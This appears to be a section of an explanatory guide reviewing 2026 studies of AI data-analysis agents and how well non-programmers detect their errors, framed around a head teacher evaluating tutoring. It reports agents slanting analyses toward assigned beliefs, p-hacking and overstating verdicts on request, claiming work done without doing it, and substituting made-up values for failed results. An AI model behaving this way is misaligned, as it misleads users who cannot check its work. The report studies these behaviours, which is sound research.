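### Tasks with a correct answer

Nobody knows the true answers to the questions above, but benchmarks for data agents mostly use tasks with a known correct answer, which makes mistakes easier to count. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,054 tasks from three such benchmarks. The tasks range from cleaning and exploring data to answering questions about financial records, and some require the agent to find the relevant files first.

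DS-STAR, the strongest existing system in most of the comparisons, scored zero on 580 of the tasks. Across the whole test, it delivered nothing usable in 84 cases. In 405 cases, it delivered a wrong result that looked normal, with no indication that anything had failed. About 42% of the answers it delivered were wrong in this way, even though the system has a built-in step for checking its own work.

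In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the code paired every row of one list with every row of the other and produced a neat-looking table with 25 rows instead of five. In another case, an agent merged two tables and lost a year of data because the merge kept only the years that appeared in both tables. Neither mistake triggered an error message.

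Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, to catch mistakes like these. For example, it rejects a merge with no pairing rule, or a filter for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR cut the number of silent errors from 405 to 289. Mistakes in transforming the data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but the most common kind of mistake, using the wrong records or the wrong scope, only fell from 17.6% to 15.6%. It is much harder to check automatically whether an analysis covers the pupils the head teacher had in mind than whether a column contains a certain value.

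These results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from researchers testing their own system, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents. Other tests show the same pattern, though. *OfficePrism* (2026) tests agents on looking up and changing business records. The best combination of model and software, which used Kimi K3, failed 101 of 420 tasks. Among the causes of failure that involved the agent's answer, nearly three quarters were wrong values, extra items or missing items, and only 4% were formatting problems. Typically the agent had confused two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), the analysis step also caused more failures than any other skill, though agents used some other skills more often.

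Older models often failed in ways that were easier to notice. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), where agents do data science on an ordinary computer desktop, GPT-4o failed mainly because it could not keep track of what was on the screen. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly avoided that problem but made mistakes in code and reasoning.

### Agents held to an employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. The models got roughly the same background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no help. Staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work.

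*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In a second round, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again none of the six models met the standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time.

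One of the failures resembles the 999 in the head teacher's spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The counts may have been accurate and the code may have done what the agent intended, so catching the error required knowing that a missing answer can mean the experiment was set up badly.

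### Which faults leave a trace in the report

The tests contain examples of all five faults that can affect the head teacher's analysis. Only some of these faults are visible in a report.

| Fault | Example from the tests | Trace in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | Two top-five lists become a table of 25 rows | Only if the result looks odd, as it does here |
| Unsuitable method | The agent estimates a different quantity from the one specified | Usually, if the report describes the method, but the reader has to recognise the problem |
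| Selective reporting | The agent tries many models and presents the most favourable | None, unless the report lists the other attempts |
| Undisclosed change | The agent uses fewer samples than the instructions required | None in the wording, though a count of records may reveal it |
| Report that does not match the output | The agent calls a hypothesis supported when the estimate points the other way | Clear if the report gives both; none if the agent made up the numbers |

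All five leave more evidence in the run log than in the report. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the full logs because it could not otherwise have checked whether the reported numbers matched the computed ones. Using the logs, the auditor found that agents told to find support searched through alternative analyses and overstated their conclusions far more often than the other agents did. It would have been hard to tell from the reports alone how many analyses an agent had tried.

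*BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, has separate labels for several faults that a report can easily conceal. One is for using a materially different method from the one in the instructions. Another is for leaving out some of the samples, and *BixBench3* notes that an analysis with missing samples may run without trouble. A third is for made-up, empty or formulaic values in place of real results, including when they hide a failed analysis.

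Agents may make this kind of substitution when they run into an obstacle, such as a missing file or a program that won't run. They can also stop and report the problem. *AutoBuddy* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a simulated workplace, gives some idea of how often each happens, though most of its tasks are not statistical. Agents stopped to ask a question or reported that they were stuck in 17.9% of 4,943 tasks. In 5.3%, they reported that the work was done although they had made no change that could be graded.

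*AutoBuddy* counts both as failures, but they affect the head teacher very differently. If the agent tells her it can't find last year's scores, she can send the file, but if it drops the adjustment for those scores without telling her and reports +2, she has no reason to look for a problem. Benchmark rankings can therefore mislead her about which agent to use. GPT-6.1 Sol identified almost 99% of the tasks it was supposed to find but came only seventh overall because it declined to finish many of them. For someone who can't read the code, an agent that stops too often may be safer than one that always delivers a result.

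### Why there is no single error rate

Error rates depend on the model, as the audit of 4,946 runs showed, and also on the software around it. Yan and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks in several systems. The share of tasks that ended in a silent error or no delivery was 30% with RADAR, 46% with the best of the existing systems and 83% with the worst. A model's reported error rate is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the system.

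Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. On the harder questions in one of the three benchmarks, DS-STAR scored only 22.8%. On the benchmark where agents normally have to search for the files they need, giving them the correct files raised the best score by an existing system only from 0.53 to 0.58 out of 1. In *AgenticDataBench*, the kinds of failure varied a lot between fields. Agents working on health care data were the least able to fix their own mistakes, largely because the files were in various unusual formats.

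An agent's results depend on what its instructions leave out as well as what they encourage. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, agents sometimes failed to match the numbers in a published study of immigration and social policy. Many of the persistent mismatches that the researchers inspected came from choices the study had not described. One was how to handle the value 999,996, which the 1996 survey used when people did not give their household income. Each run had to make these choices itself, so the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000. These runs were wrong if judged against the published numbers, but a competent human with the same incomplete description could easily have failed to match them too.

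The last source of variation is the standard used to judge the analysis. A benchmark usually marks the final answer, and *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) points out that an agent can get this right without having done the intended analysis. An agent that used the wrong column but happened to get the right number would pass the benchmark, though a referee who read the log would reject its work. A strict standard can also mark sound work as wrong. The agent that counted shares and the agent that counted dollars would both pass a review of their methods, but if the answer key contained only the figure in dollars, the agent that counted shares would score zero.

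To roughly estimate her own risk, the head teacher could start with the 5% to 29% of runs that the auditor rejected under the neutral request. Newer models would probably do better. But her risk could also be higher, because Bertran and colleagues told their agents exactly what quantity to estimate, while she has only asked hers whether the tutoring worked.

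## Can an analysis be slanted and still look sound in the report?

The head teacher set up the tutoring scheme herself, and she might mention in her request that she is sure it helps. If that remark influences the agent, an auditor might still find nothing to reject in the result. The agent could make only defensible choices but favour those that produce a gain, or it could compute +2 correctly and then describe it too favourably. Researchers observed both in experiments in 2026. The experiments gave conflicting results about what triggers this, and the newest models resist some pressures that influenced slightly older ones.

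### Opposite beliefs about the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data but opposing beliefs. One of their four questions was whether immigration affects public support for welfare, which Breznau and colleagues had put to 73 human teams. Half of the agents received a short description of a scientist strongly against immigration, and the other half received one of a scientist strongly in favour. All received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and nobody asked them for a particular result.

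Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. The researchers ran 20 agents for each belief and did the same for three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the mix of bacteria in the gut affects body weight. That made 160 reports, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

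On every question, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. For immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or 2 percentage points. That gap is big because the median estimate in a larger pool of the agents' analyses was less than a fifth of a percentage point.

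Among 42 human teams with a known stance on immigration, the same gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. This comparison is uncertain because the human figure comes from the data behind Borjas and Breznau's claim of ideological bias, and Auspurg and Brüderl found that the claim depends on how the paper coded a few teams. The human bias that the agents seem to have reproduced may therefore not exist. The gap between the agents doesn't depend on the human comparison, though.

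To test whether the gap depended on a real pattern in the data, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link between immigration and attitudes. The agents still reported conflicting results. The gap shrank to 0.008, but with these data it could only have come from the agents' choices. A gap also remained when the researchers told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and when they used Codex with GPT-5.4 instead.

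### How the gap grew

In the first round, the two groups' average estimates were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap widened over the following rounds because the agents used each set of results to decide what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. In the final step, selection, the typical agent picked a finding that suited its belief better than the average model in its last round did. Both steps added substantially to the gap on every question.

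Exploration can go wrong even when each step is reasonable. In the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple model and found nearly the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the result "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with more immigrants may differ in other ways, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That objection is a good one, but the agent raised it against a result that contradicted its belief, while the anti-immigration agent accepted the same result.

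The head teacher's agent could do the same with the twenty leavers. An agent that expects tutoring to work might see an unclear +2, wonder whether including pupils who gave up hides the benefit, and drop them. An agent that expects tutoring to fail might start with the finishers, see +5, and wonder whether the comparison is fair. Either doubt would look sensible in a report.

Some choices mattered much more than others. Miao and colleagues pooled the models that their agents had tried on the immigration question, added those of 20 agents with no assigned belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed a review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. Models that used the share of foreign-born residents to measure immigration mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents were more likely than the anti-immigration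 agents to use flows and less likely to use shares. Either measure is defensible, and a report would normally name the one used.

### What the reviewers could see

Most of the slanted analyses, 137 of 160 (86%), passed review. Before the review, another AI agent repaired any faults it found in how each analysis calculated its uncertainty. GPT-5.4 then read a structured summary of each one, covering the outcome, sample, control variables and statistical method, and judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. Pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question. The gaps above come only from analyses that passed.

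Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed each analysis in a random sample of 40, without knowing that an AI agent had done the work. A majority of reviewers passed 31 of them (78%). But the reviewers agreed only weakly with each other, with pairs averaging 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts might well give the head teacher different answers about whether her agent's method was sound.

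GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 28 of the 40 analyses, whereas a reviewer who passed everything would have agreed with them on 31. The 86% is therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers' 78% (31 of 40) is better evidence, though it comes from a small sample.

Better reviewers would not have solved the main problem, because each summary described one analysis and omitted the other 99. Reviewers also had instructions not to fail an analysis just because they would have made different choices. That rule is reasonable for finding errors, but it lets an agent pass with any defensible model, including one chosen for its result.

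The summaries did contain most of what determined the answer. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict, from a description of the choices alone, whether an estimate would be positive or negative. Given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it identified which was which about 92% of the time. But it was trained on thousands of other analyses of the same data, and a person reading a single report has nothing to compare it with.

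### The same experiment with newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of the experiment and found that the data file Miao and colleagues had released assigned some respondents to the wrong country and had mismatches in the columns for the survey answers. The likely cause was a faulty merge of two files. Gunsilius and colleagues rebuilt the file from the original surveys and ran the agents on both versions.

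The result was largely the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table uses z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A z-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

| Runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Significant results that fit the agent's belief | Gap in average z-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 62% | −4.2 |
| Rerun on the released file | 57% | −3.8 |
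| Rerun on the corrected file | 59% | −4.5 |

(The original paper's text gives the gap as −5.7, but Gunsilius and colleagues measured −4.2 from its own chart.)

They suspect that the fault was introduced when the file was prepared for release and did not affect the published analysis. Either way, it is a little alarming that a file with people in the wrong countries could produce such similar results. A principal can't infer from a plausible answer that the data behind it were correct.

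When Gunsilius and colleagues switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents reported a significant result that fitted its assigned belief. The gaps in the average z-statistic were 0.4 and 0.2, close to zero and in the direction opposite to the assigned beliefs. They point to work by Queen and Zou, who found that most findings about language models fade or disappear within 15 months. Zou is also one of the three researchers behind the original experiment.

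So the experiment is poor evidence about how current agents respond to an assigned belief, but it is still good evidence about what a review can miss. Gunsilius and colleagues found the same weakness with a newer model. They asked GPT-6-Luna agents for the most statistically compelling finding in the fast-food data. The agents could measure employment in several ways, such as total headcount or full-time equivalents, and could choose whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. They picked each of the main options at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, then checked the analyses for major errors and passed 98.5% of them.

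### When the verdict moves and the numbers do not

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also used the immigration question, but examined the agents' computations and conclusions separately. (This is the experiment with Claude Code and Codex that appeared earlier under another title, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*) The agents were given the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They had to write a plan before running anything, carry it out and choose one of three verdicts: support for the hypothesis, lack of support, or not testable.

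Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief changed some of their methods but barely changed their results. Claude Code tended to include more countries and use simpler models, while Codex kept mostly the same countries and made its models more complex. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, but chance could easily produce these differences.

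The researchers then asked the agents outright to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Codex again changed little, from 3 supporting verdicts to 5, but Claude Code went from 2 (10%) to 18 (90%).

Its estimates hardly justified this. In a typical run without the request, 18.7% of Claude Code's estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts. With the request, 26.0% were, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlapped. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had reversed, when the numbers showed almost no effect of the request.

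This seems to be mainly because the agent avoided committing to a decision rule. A typical rule in Claude Code's ordinary plans was to declare the hypothesis supported if at least four of the six survey questions gave a significantly negative result. Such a rule is hard to satisfy by accident or dispute afterwards.

Suppose the head teacher's pupils sat tests in six subjects, and the plan counts tutoring as a success if at least four show a significant gain. Two subjects show significant gains, three show small gains that chance could explain, and one shows a small loss. Tutoring fails under that rule, but without it the agent can write that tutored pupils did better in five subjects out of six, which is true and sounds like success. Yet if tutoring did nothing and the subjects were independent, tutored pupils would still do better in five or more subjects about 11% of the time. This would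 happen more often in a real school, because pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others.

Under the ordinary request, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule (12 by another count in the paper). When the request asked for supporting results, 8 of 20 did. Among the runs without a rule, at least 10 of 12 found support when asked for it, compared with 2 of 9 under the ordinary request.

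But leaving the rule out of the plan can't explain every finding of support. Eighteen runs found support and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 runs with a rule must have found support too. Ten of the ordinary conclusions cited the rule from the plan, but only two did so after the request. So in at least four runs, the agent wrote down a rule, declared support and never mentioned the rule in its conclusion.

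Openly loosening the standard was less common, with three clear cases. In one, the agent said after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates in the predicted direction were enough for support. In another, it chose a more lenient count over the non-significant test that its own plan had specified. In the third, it relied on a p-value of 0.10. Five Codex runs, up from one, loosened the standard more subtly by accepting a significant result for either of two measures of immigration, which gave the hypothesis two chances to pass.

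Alizadeh and colleagues do not take this as evidence of deliberate deception, and they note that only one of the two agents did it, on one question. Claude Code had also been asked to find support. But someone who asks an agent for "the results that back this up" is asking for much the same thing, perhaps without realising it, and the answer may be a generous reading of ordinary estimates.

### How far agents defer to the principal

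An agent that defers to its user lets her wishes influence its conclusions. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. It matters more when the user can't read code, because she depends on the agent's conclusions and may have told it what she hopes to find.

The audit by Bertran and colleagues suggested that opinions matter less than explicit demands. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 640 sessions. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. According to Miao and colleagues, both studies found that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary requests and hints about the desired direction produced only modest shifts. The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues fits this fairly well, except that the explicit request changed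 the verdict far more than the estimates.

All these studies used real data, so nobody could be sure that an agent had moved away from the truth. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) avoided this problem by simulating the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in an effect that took time to appear and differed between groups, so an analyst had real choices to make but there was still a correct answer. They gave the task to 14 language models, with and without cues about which result would be welcome.

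They distinguish two qualities of an analyst. Intelligence is the ability to reach the correct conclusion from the data. Integrity means that the conclusion depends only on the evidence, so it should stay the same when only the hoped-for result changes. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most under pressure.

A more capable model might be more likely to slant an analysis towards the answer someone wants, because it knows more ways to analyse the data and is better at picking up what that answer is. Training may make this worse if people give higher ratings to answers they agree with. But a capable model should also be better at recognising that the person's hopes have no bearing on the answer. Allen and Peterson set out both arguments before testing them, and their results support the first.

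That was in February 2026, and the results from newer models are more mixed. In one test by Gunsilius and colleagues, the request supposedly came from a think tank that favoured immigration and needed a compelling finding for a policy briefing. GPT-6-Luna reported that a 10-point higher share of immigrants was associated with 4.6 points lower support for the unemployed on a 100-point scale, which was bad news for the client. When the researchers repeated the request 20 times, the agent led with this analysis in 13 runs. With a similar request from an anti-immigration team, it did so in 11 of 20. The agent did favour significant results, but apparently regardless of which side they helped.

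Claude Sonnet 5.5 went further and often refused the request. On the fast-food data, a keyword search found that it had declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97.1% of its runs. In one run, it wrote that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". GPT-6-Luna declined in only 3 of 3,000 runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in none. But when Gunsilius and colleagues asked Sonnet for one compelling finding in data with no effects, it reported a significant result 74% of the time.

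A head teacher therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable agent will challenge the answer she wants, or that it will go along with it. It is safer for her not to tell the agent which answer she would like.

### Why the experiments disagree

An assigned belief changed the results in one experiment but not in two others, while a request for support changed the verdicts but not the estimates. The experiments differ in several ways that probably affected these results.

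| Experiment | Language models | Result it counted | Effect of the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, assigned belief | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One model picked from 100 | Estimates followed the belief |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, same beliefs | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | One model picked from 100 | None in the direction of the belief |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, stated belief | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | All models in the run, plus the verdict | No clear change |
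| Alizadeh and colleagues, request for support | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | All models in the run, plus the verdict | Claude Code's verdicts changed, its estimates barely did |

The answer depends largely on how freely the agent can search. Miao and colleagues required each agent to produce 100 models, varying everything from the sample to the control variables. They also reminded the agent of its perspective at the start of each round and encouraged it to trust its own judgement about which findings mattered. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief only once, at the start. They then required the agent to write its plan before running any analysis and told it not to tune the results.

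The number of models matters because a gap that is near zero in the first round can grow over the next nine. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran about 53 models on average under the ordinary request, and Codex ran about 18. Those numbers are also large, but many of the models were checks that the agents had planned in advance, which left them less freedom to search for a particular result.

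The studies also measured different things, which may matter even more. Miao and colleagues looked at the one estimate each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of a run's estimates, so if an agent ran 50 sensible models and highlighted the most convenient one, the average would hardly change. Their finding that the estimates barely moved therefore mainly shows that the agents didn't slant the whole set of models. The agents could still have been selective about which estimates they highlighted.

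Of these differences, only the age of the language model has been tested fairly cleanly. Gunsilius and colleagues kept the task and the beliefs the same and changed the model, and the effect disappeared. But GPT-6-Luna, which ignored its assigned beliefs, almost always reported a significant result when asked for a compelling finding in data with no effects. Newer agents may still slant analyses, but in response to different things.

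### What a careful reader can catch

The head teacher can catch a slanted verdict without reading any code if she has the estimate, its uncertainty and the decision rule. If a report gives a difference of +2 points, a range from −0.8 to +4.8 and the conclusion that tutoring works, the conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. She should also be wary if there is no rule, if one appears only after the results, or if the agent counts how many results point the right way instead of how many are significant. Someone who made these comparisons would probably doubt most of Claude Code's 18 supporting verdicts, because the agents had to save a table of all their estimates. An ordinary report may contain only one estimate, which leaves much less to compare.

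A slanted choice is harder to recognise, even when the report states it. If the agent writes that it analysed the 80 pupils who finished, the head teacher can object that she meant every pupil. But a reader who learns that an analysis measured immigration by the flow of new arrivals has no particular reason to object, and no way of knowing that another common measure usually gives a result in the opposite direction.

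Sometimes the agent itself warns her. Gunsilius and colleagues checked the openings of reports that presented a significant finding in data with no effects. The opening gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding in 31% of these reports from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 35% from Claude Opus 5.5, 70% from GPT-6.1-Sol and 85% from GPT-6-Luna. All of these findings were false, so a warning is worth heeding, but a finding presented without one can still be false.

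If an agent tries many analyses and discloses only one, careful reading of the report won't reveal the others. Suppose one agent decides in advance to compare the finishers with the untutored pupils and adjust for last year's scores. It runs that analysis once and reports +3.8. A second agent tries 100 versions, picks the same one because it likes the result, and also reports +3.8. The two reports could be identical word for word, including the p-value and the sensible explanation of why last year's scores matter. An expert reviewer would have to pass both or fail both, because the only difference is in the 99 results that the second agent left out.

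## How well do people who do not program find the faults?

People who don't program can't reliably find the faults, even when they know the subject, expect mistakes and can earn money by finding them. They catch some, mostly ones stated openly in a description of the analysis. They tend to miss what the description leaves out, and they rarely compare its claims with the numbers. The trained reviewers who passed most of the slanted analyses at least understood the methods, which the head teacher may not.

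### Eight marketing analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the shortcomings in eight analyses. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist, but all used marketing data at work at least once a month. The data covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at an invented television company. An AI model wrote and ran code for each analysis, then described its methods and results in plain language. The participants saw the description but not the code.

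Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, so they couldn't just skim it. They earned $8, with a further $6 for the three who did best.

Every analysis had at least one flaw that Virk and Liu had identified themselves. These are some of them:

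| Request | Flaw | What would help someone notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only a price of $1,000 | Statistics, or just careful reading |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Knowledge of marketing |
| Find the conditions that maximise sales | Adjusts competitors' online advertising, which the company can't control | Knowledge of marketing |
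| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares each week's sales only with the same week's marketing | Statistics |

The participants found no flaw consistently. Often only one of the ten mentioned a given flaw, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Half of them noticed that the pricing analysis had tried only one price. Most did not notice that holidays were missing, although seasonal sales are basic knowledge in marketing.

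All ten also accepted an analysis that looked for the best level of things like advertising only within the range the company had already tried. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. A statistician might defend the limit because the data contain no evidence about higher spending, but a manager would still want to question it.

A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain why people missed flaws. Nearly three quarters of the flaws they found involved technical content, and several of the ones they missed required no statistics to spot. They also raised some objections that were wrong. For example, one person wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

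Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to spot in a paragraph of text, and that readers couldn't think of alternatives to them. In a second survey, they divided each description into separate steps. They gave each of 18 people four descriptions in this form and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

With separate steps, 8 of 9 people noticed that the pricing analysis had tried only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. The steps made a substantial difference only for this flaw, which was fairly obvious. Luck may also have played a part, since with so few people, a gap at least this large would turn up about 14% of the time even if the steps had no effect.

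Adding the alternatives lowered the figure for the same flaw to 4 of 9. But on four of the other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, and many of the alternatives, such as a different formula for measuring prediction error, were too technical for the participants to judge. Perhaps the lists made some people think harder and discouraged others.

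### Why the test was a favourable one

Virk and Liu checked every description against the code and corrected it by hand where necessary. Unlike the head teacher, the participants could therefore rely on each description to be an accurate and complete account of what the code did.

Suppose her agent reads the 999 as a test score. If its description were corrected in this way, she would read that the code counted 999 as a pupil's score out of 100, and she would surely object. But an agent that hadn't detected its mistake would just report that untutored pupils averaged 77.3. The surveys tested only whether people recognise an unsuitable method from an honest description. Hidden implementation errors, undisclosed changes and results that don't match the output are probably harder to detect, and the surveys didn't test for these.

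In other respects the participants were worse off than she is. They had no charts, and because the company was invented, they couldn't remember what had happened there in a particular week. One chief marketing officer objected that nothing backed up the results. The samples were small, and the flaws came from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, so a current agent would probably make fewer of them.

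### Working with a newer agent

In more recent studies, people have worked with an agent themselves instead of judging a finished text. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. As stated in the instructions, the data did not record who had left.

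The agent usually made up the missing column. For example, it might label people as leavers if they work long hours and seldom meet their manager, and then train a model to predict those labels from hours and meetings. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate because it only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, so it provides no information about who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage.

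Fifteen participants finished with a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the participants responsible noticed, although four of them counted as experts by their self-rated experience and skills. Only two participants spotted or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Even the AI model that helped the researchers with grading sometimes missed it. Ma and colleagues chose the task because it tends to produce this error, so 11 out of 15 is not a typical error rate. It is more worrying that eight of the 20 participants could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left, even though the instructions had told them.

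Some participants tried to check the agent's work. One designer pasted the instructions into the agent and later asked whether the result met all the requirements. Another participant had several agents criticise each other's work. Both completed an analysis, but neither found the leakage. A third kept reading the agent's output but admitted that they could not "really pick out issues". Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with this kind of work finished more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

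Ma and colleagues also asked people to review a different analysis without AI help and recorded which defects they noticed. The text of the analysis stated that it excluded employees who had not adopted the tool it was meant to evaluate, and about 70% of people objected to this. Nobody noticed that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean. Someone could have caught this without any code by comparing a sentence with the number it described.

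Novices do better on simple tasks. In early 2024, Ochoa, Huang and Shao gave 39 graduate students in educational technology three tasks to do with ChatGPT-4 (*Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics*, 2025). The easy task included listing struggling pupils from their test scores, and the hard one involved joining files and drawing a network from a log. On the easy and medium tasks, the 11 novices in data analysis scored, on average, within one point out of ten of the more experienced participants. On the hard task, the novices averaged 5.4 and the others 9.0. The sample was too small to establish that the gap grows with difficulty.

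People who checked their results, for example by looking through the spreadsheet or redoing a sum on a calculator, also scored higher. Careful people may do better for other reasons, so the checking did not necessarily cause the higher scores. Most of the tasks involved finding out what had happened. A head teacher could probably get a correct list of pupils below the pass mark by checking in this way, but that doesn't mean she could judge an estimate of the effect of tutoring.

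### How people come to accept a wrong answer

When people accept a wrong answer, it is often because the agent's steps seem sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied employees of a large technology firm who were checking an agent that looks things up on the web, a problem similar to checking data analysis. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed. In a later experiment, several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable or logical.

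A tidy chart can also lead people to trust a result without checking it. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data analysis or charts use ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars. Many participants trusted the results because ChatGPT had done what they asked and the charts looked clear. In 60 sessions, the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data behind a chart.

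ChatGPT gave two participants charts of film budgets and takings over time that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends. One chart showed the average per film in each year and the other showed the yearly total, a choice ChatGPT had made without pointing it out. Totals can rise while averages fall if studios release more films. Each participant saw only one chart, so neither had reason to suspect that another choice would reverse the trend.

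Omissions are hard to see for much the same reason. In Virk and Liu's first survey, one task called for new variables that might help to predict sales, and nobody named a variable that the AI should have added but hadn't. To question something missing from a report, a reader first has to think of it herself. If the report says that 80 tutored pupils gained 5 points, the head teacher will notice the missing 20 only if she remembers that 100 pupils started.

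Virk and Liu think the marketers overlooked holidays because people struggle to apply what they know when they read an unfamiliar technical account. Someone working out what a "train-test split" is may not also ask whether the analysis makes sense for December.

People seem to use their knowledge more easily when they can see concrete records. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed 22 people at a software company checking analyses that an older version of ChatGPT had produced. One of them realised that a list of Bollywood films was wrong because it included *Jurassic World*. Another thought that 2,800 flights in a day sounded like a lot and went back to examine the procedure. A third looked at the product table and found that a ranking of Nivea products had left out the brand "Nivea Men".

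The participants had more experience with data than many people who have AI agents analyse data for them. All 22 analysed data in some way, although 13 were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. Still, none of these three discoveries required statistics.

### Which displays help

Gu and colleagues gave participants the original data, the tables from each intermediate step, summary charts, a plain-language explanation and the code. Participants usually began with the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. Once something looked wrong, they often turned to the data. One program manager who had never written code noticed a problem in a comparison of hotel rankings by looking through the tables.

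The explanations helped some people and misled others. One participant used the AI's account of its method to work out what the answer should be, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. The same misunderstanding had shaped both the account and the answer. Participants checked faulty analyses 39 times and noticed nothing wrong in at least five of those checks. The study had no comparison group without the tables, so nobody knows how many more faults participants would have missed if they had not had them.

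Biologists in a newer study also preferred to go back to the original material. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten researchers, some of whom hardly coded, use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own images of tissue. A typical step was to have the agent outline the cells, which a biologist can check by laying the outlines over the image.

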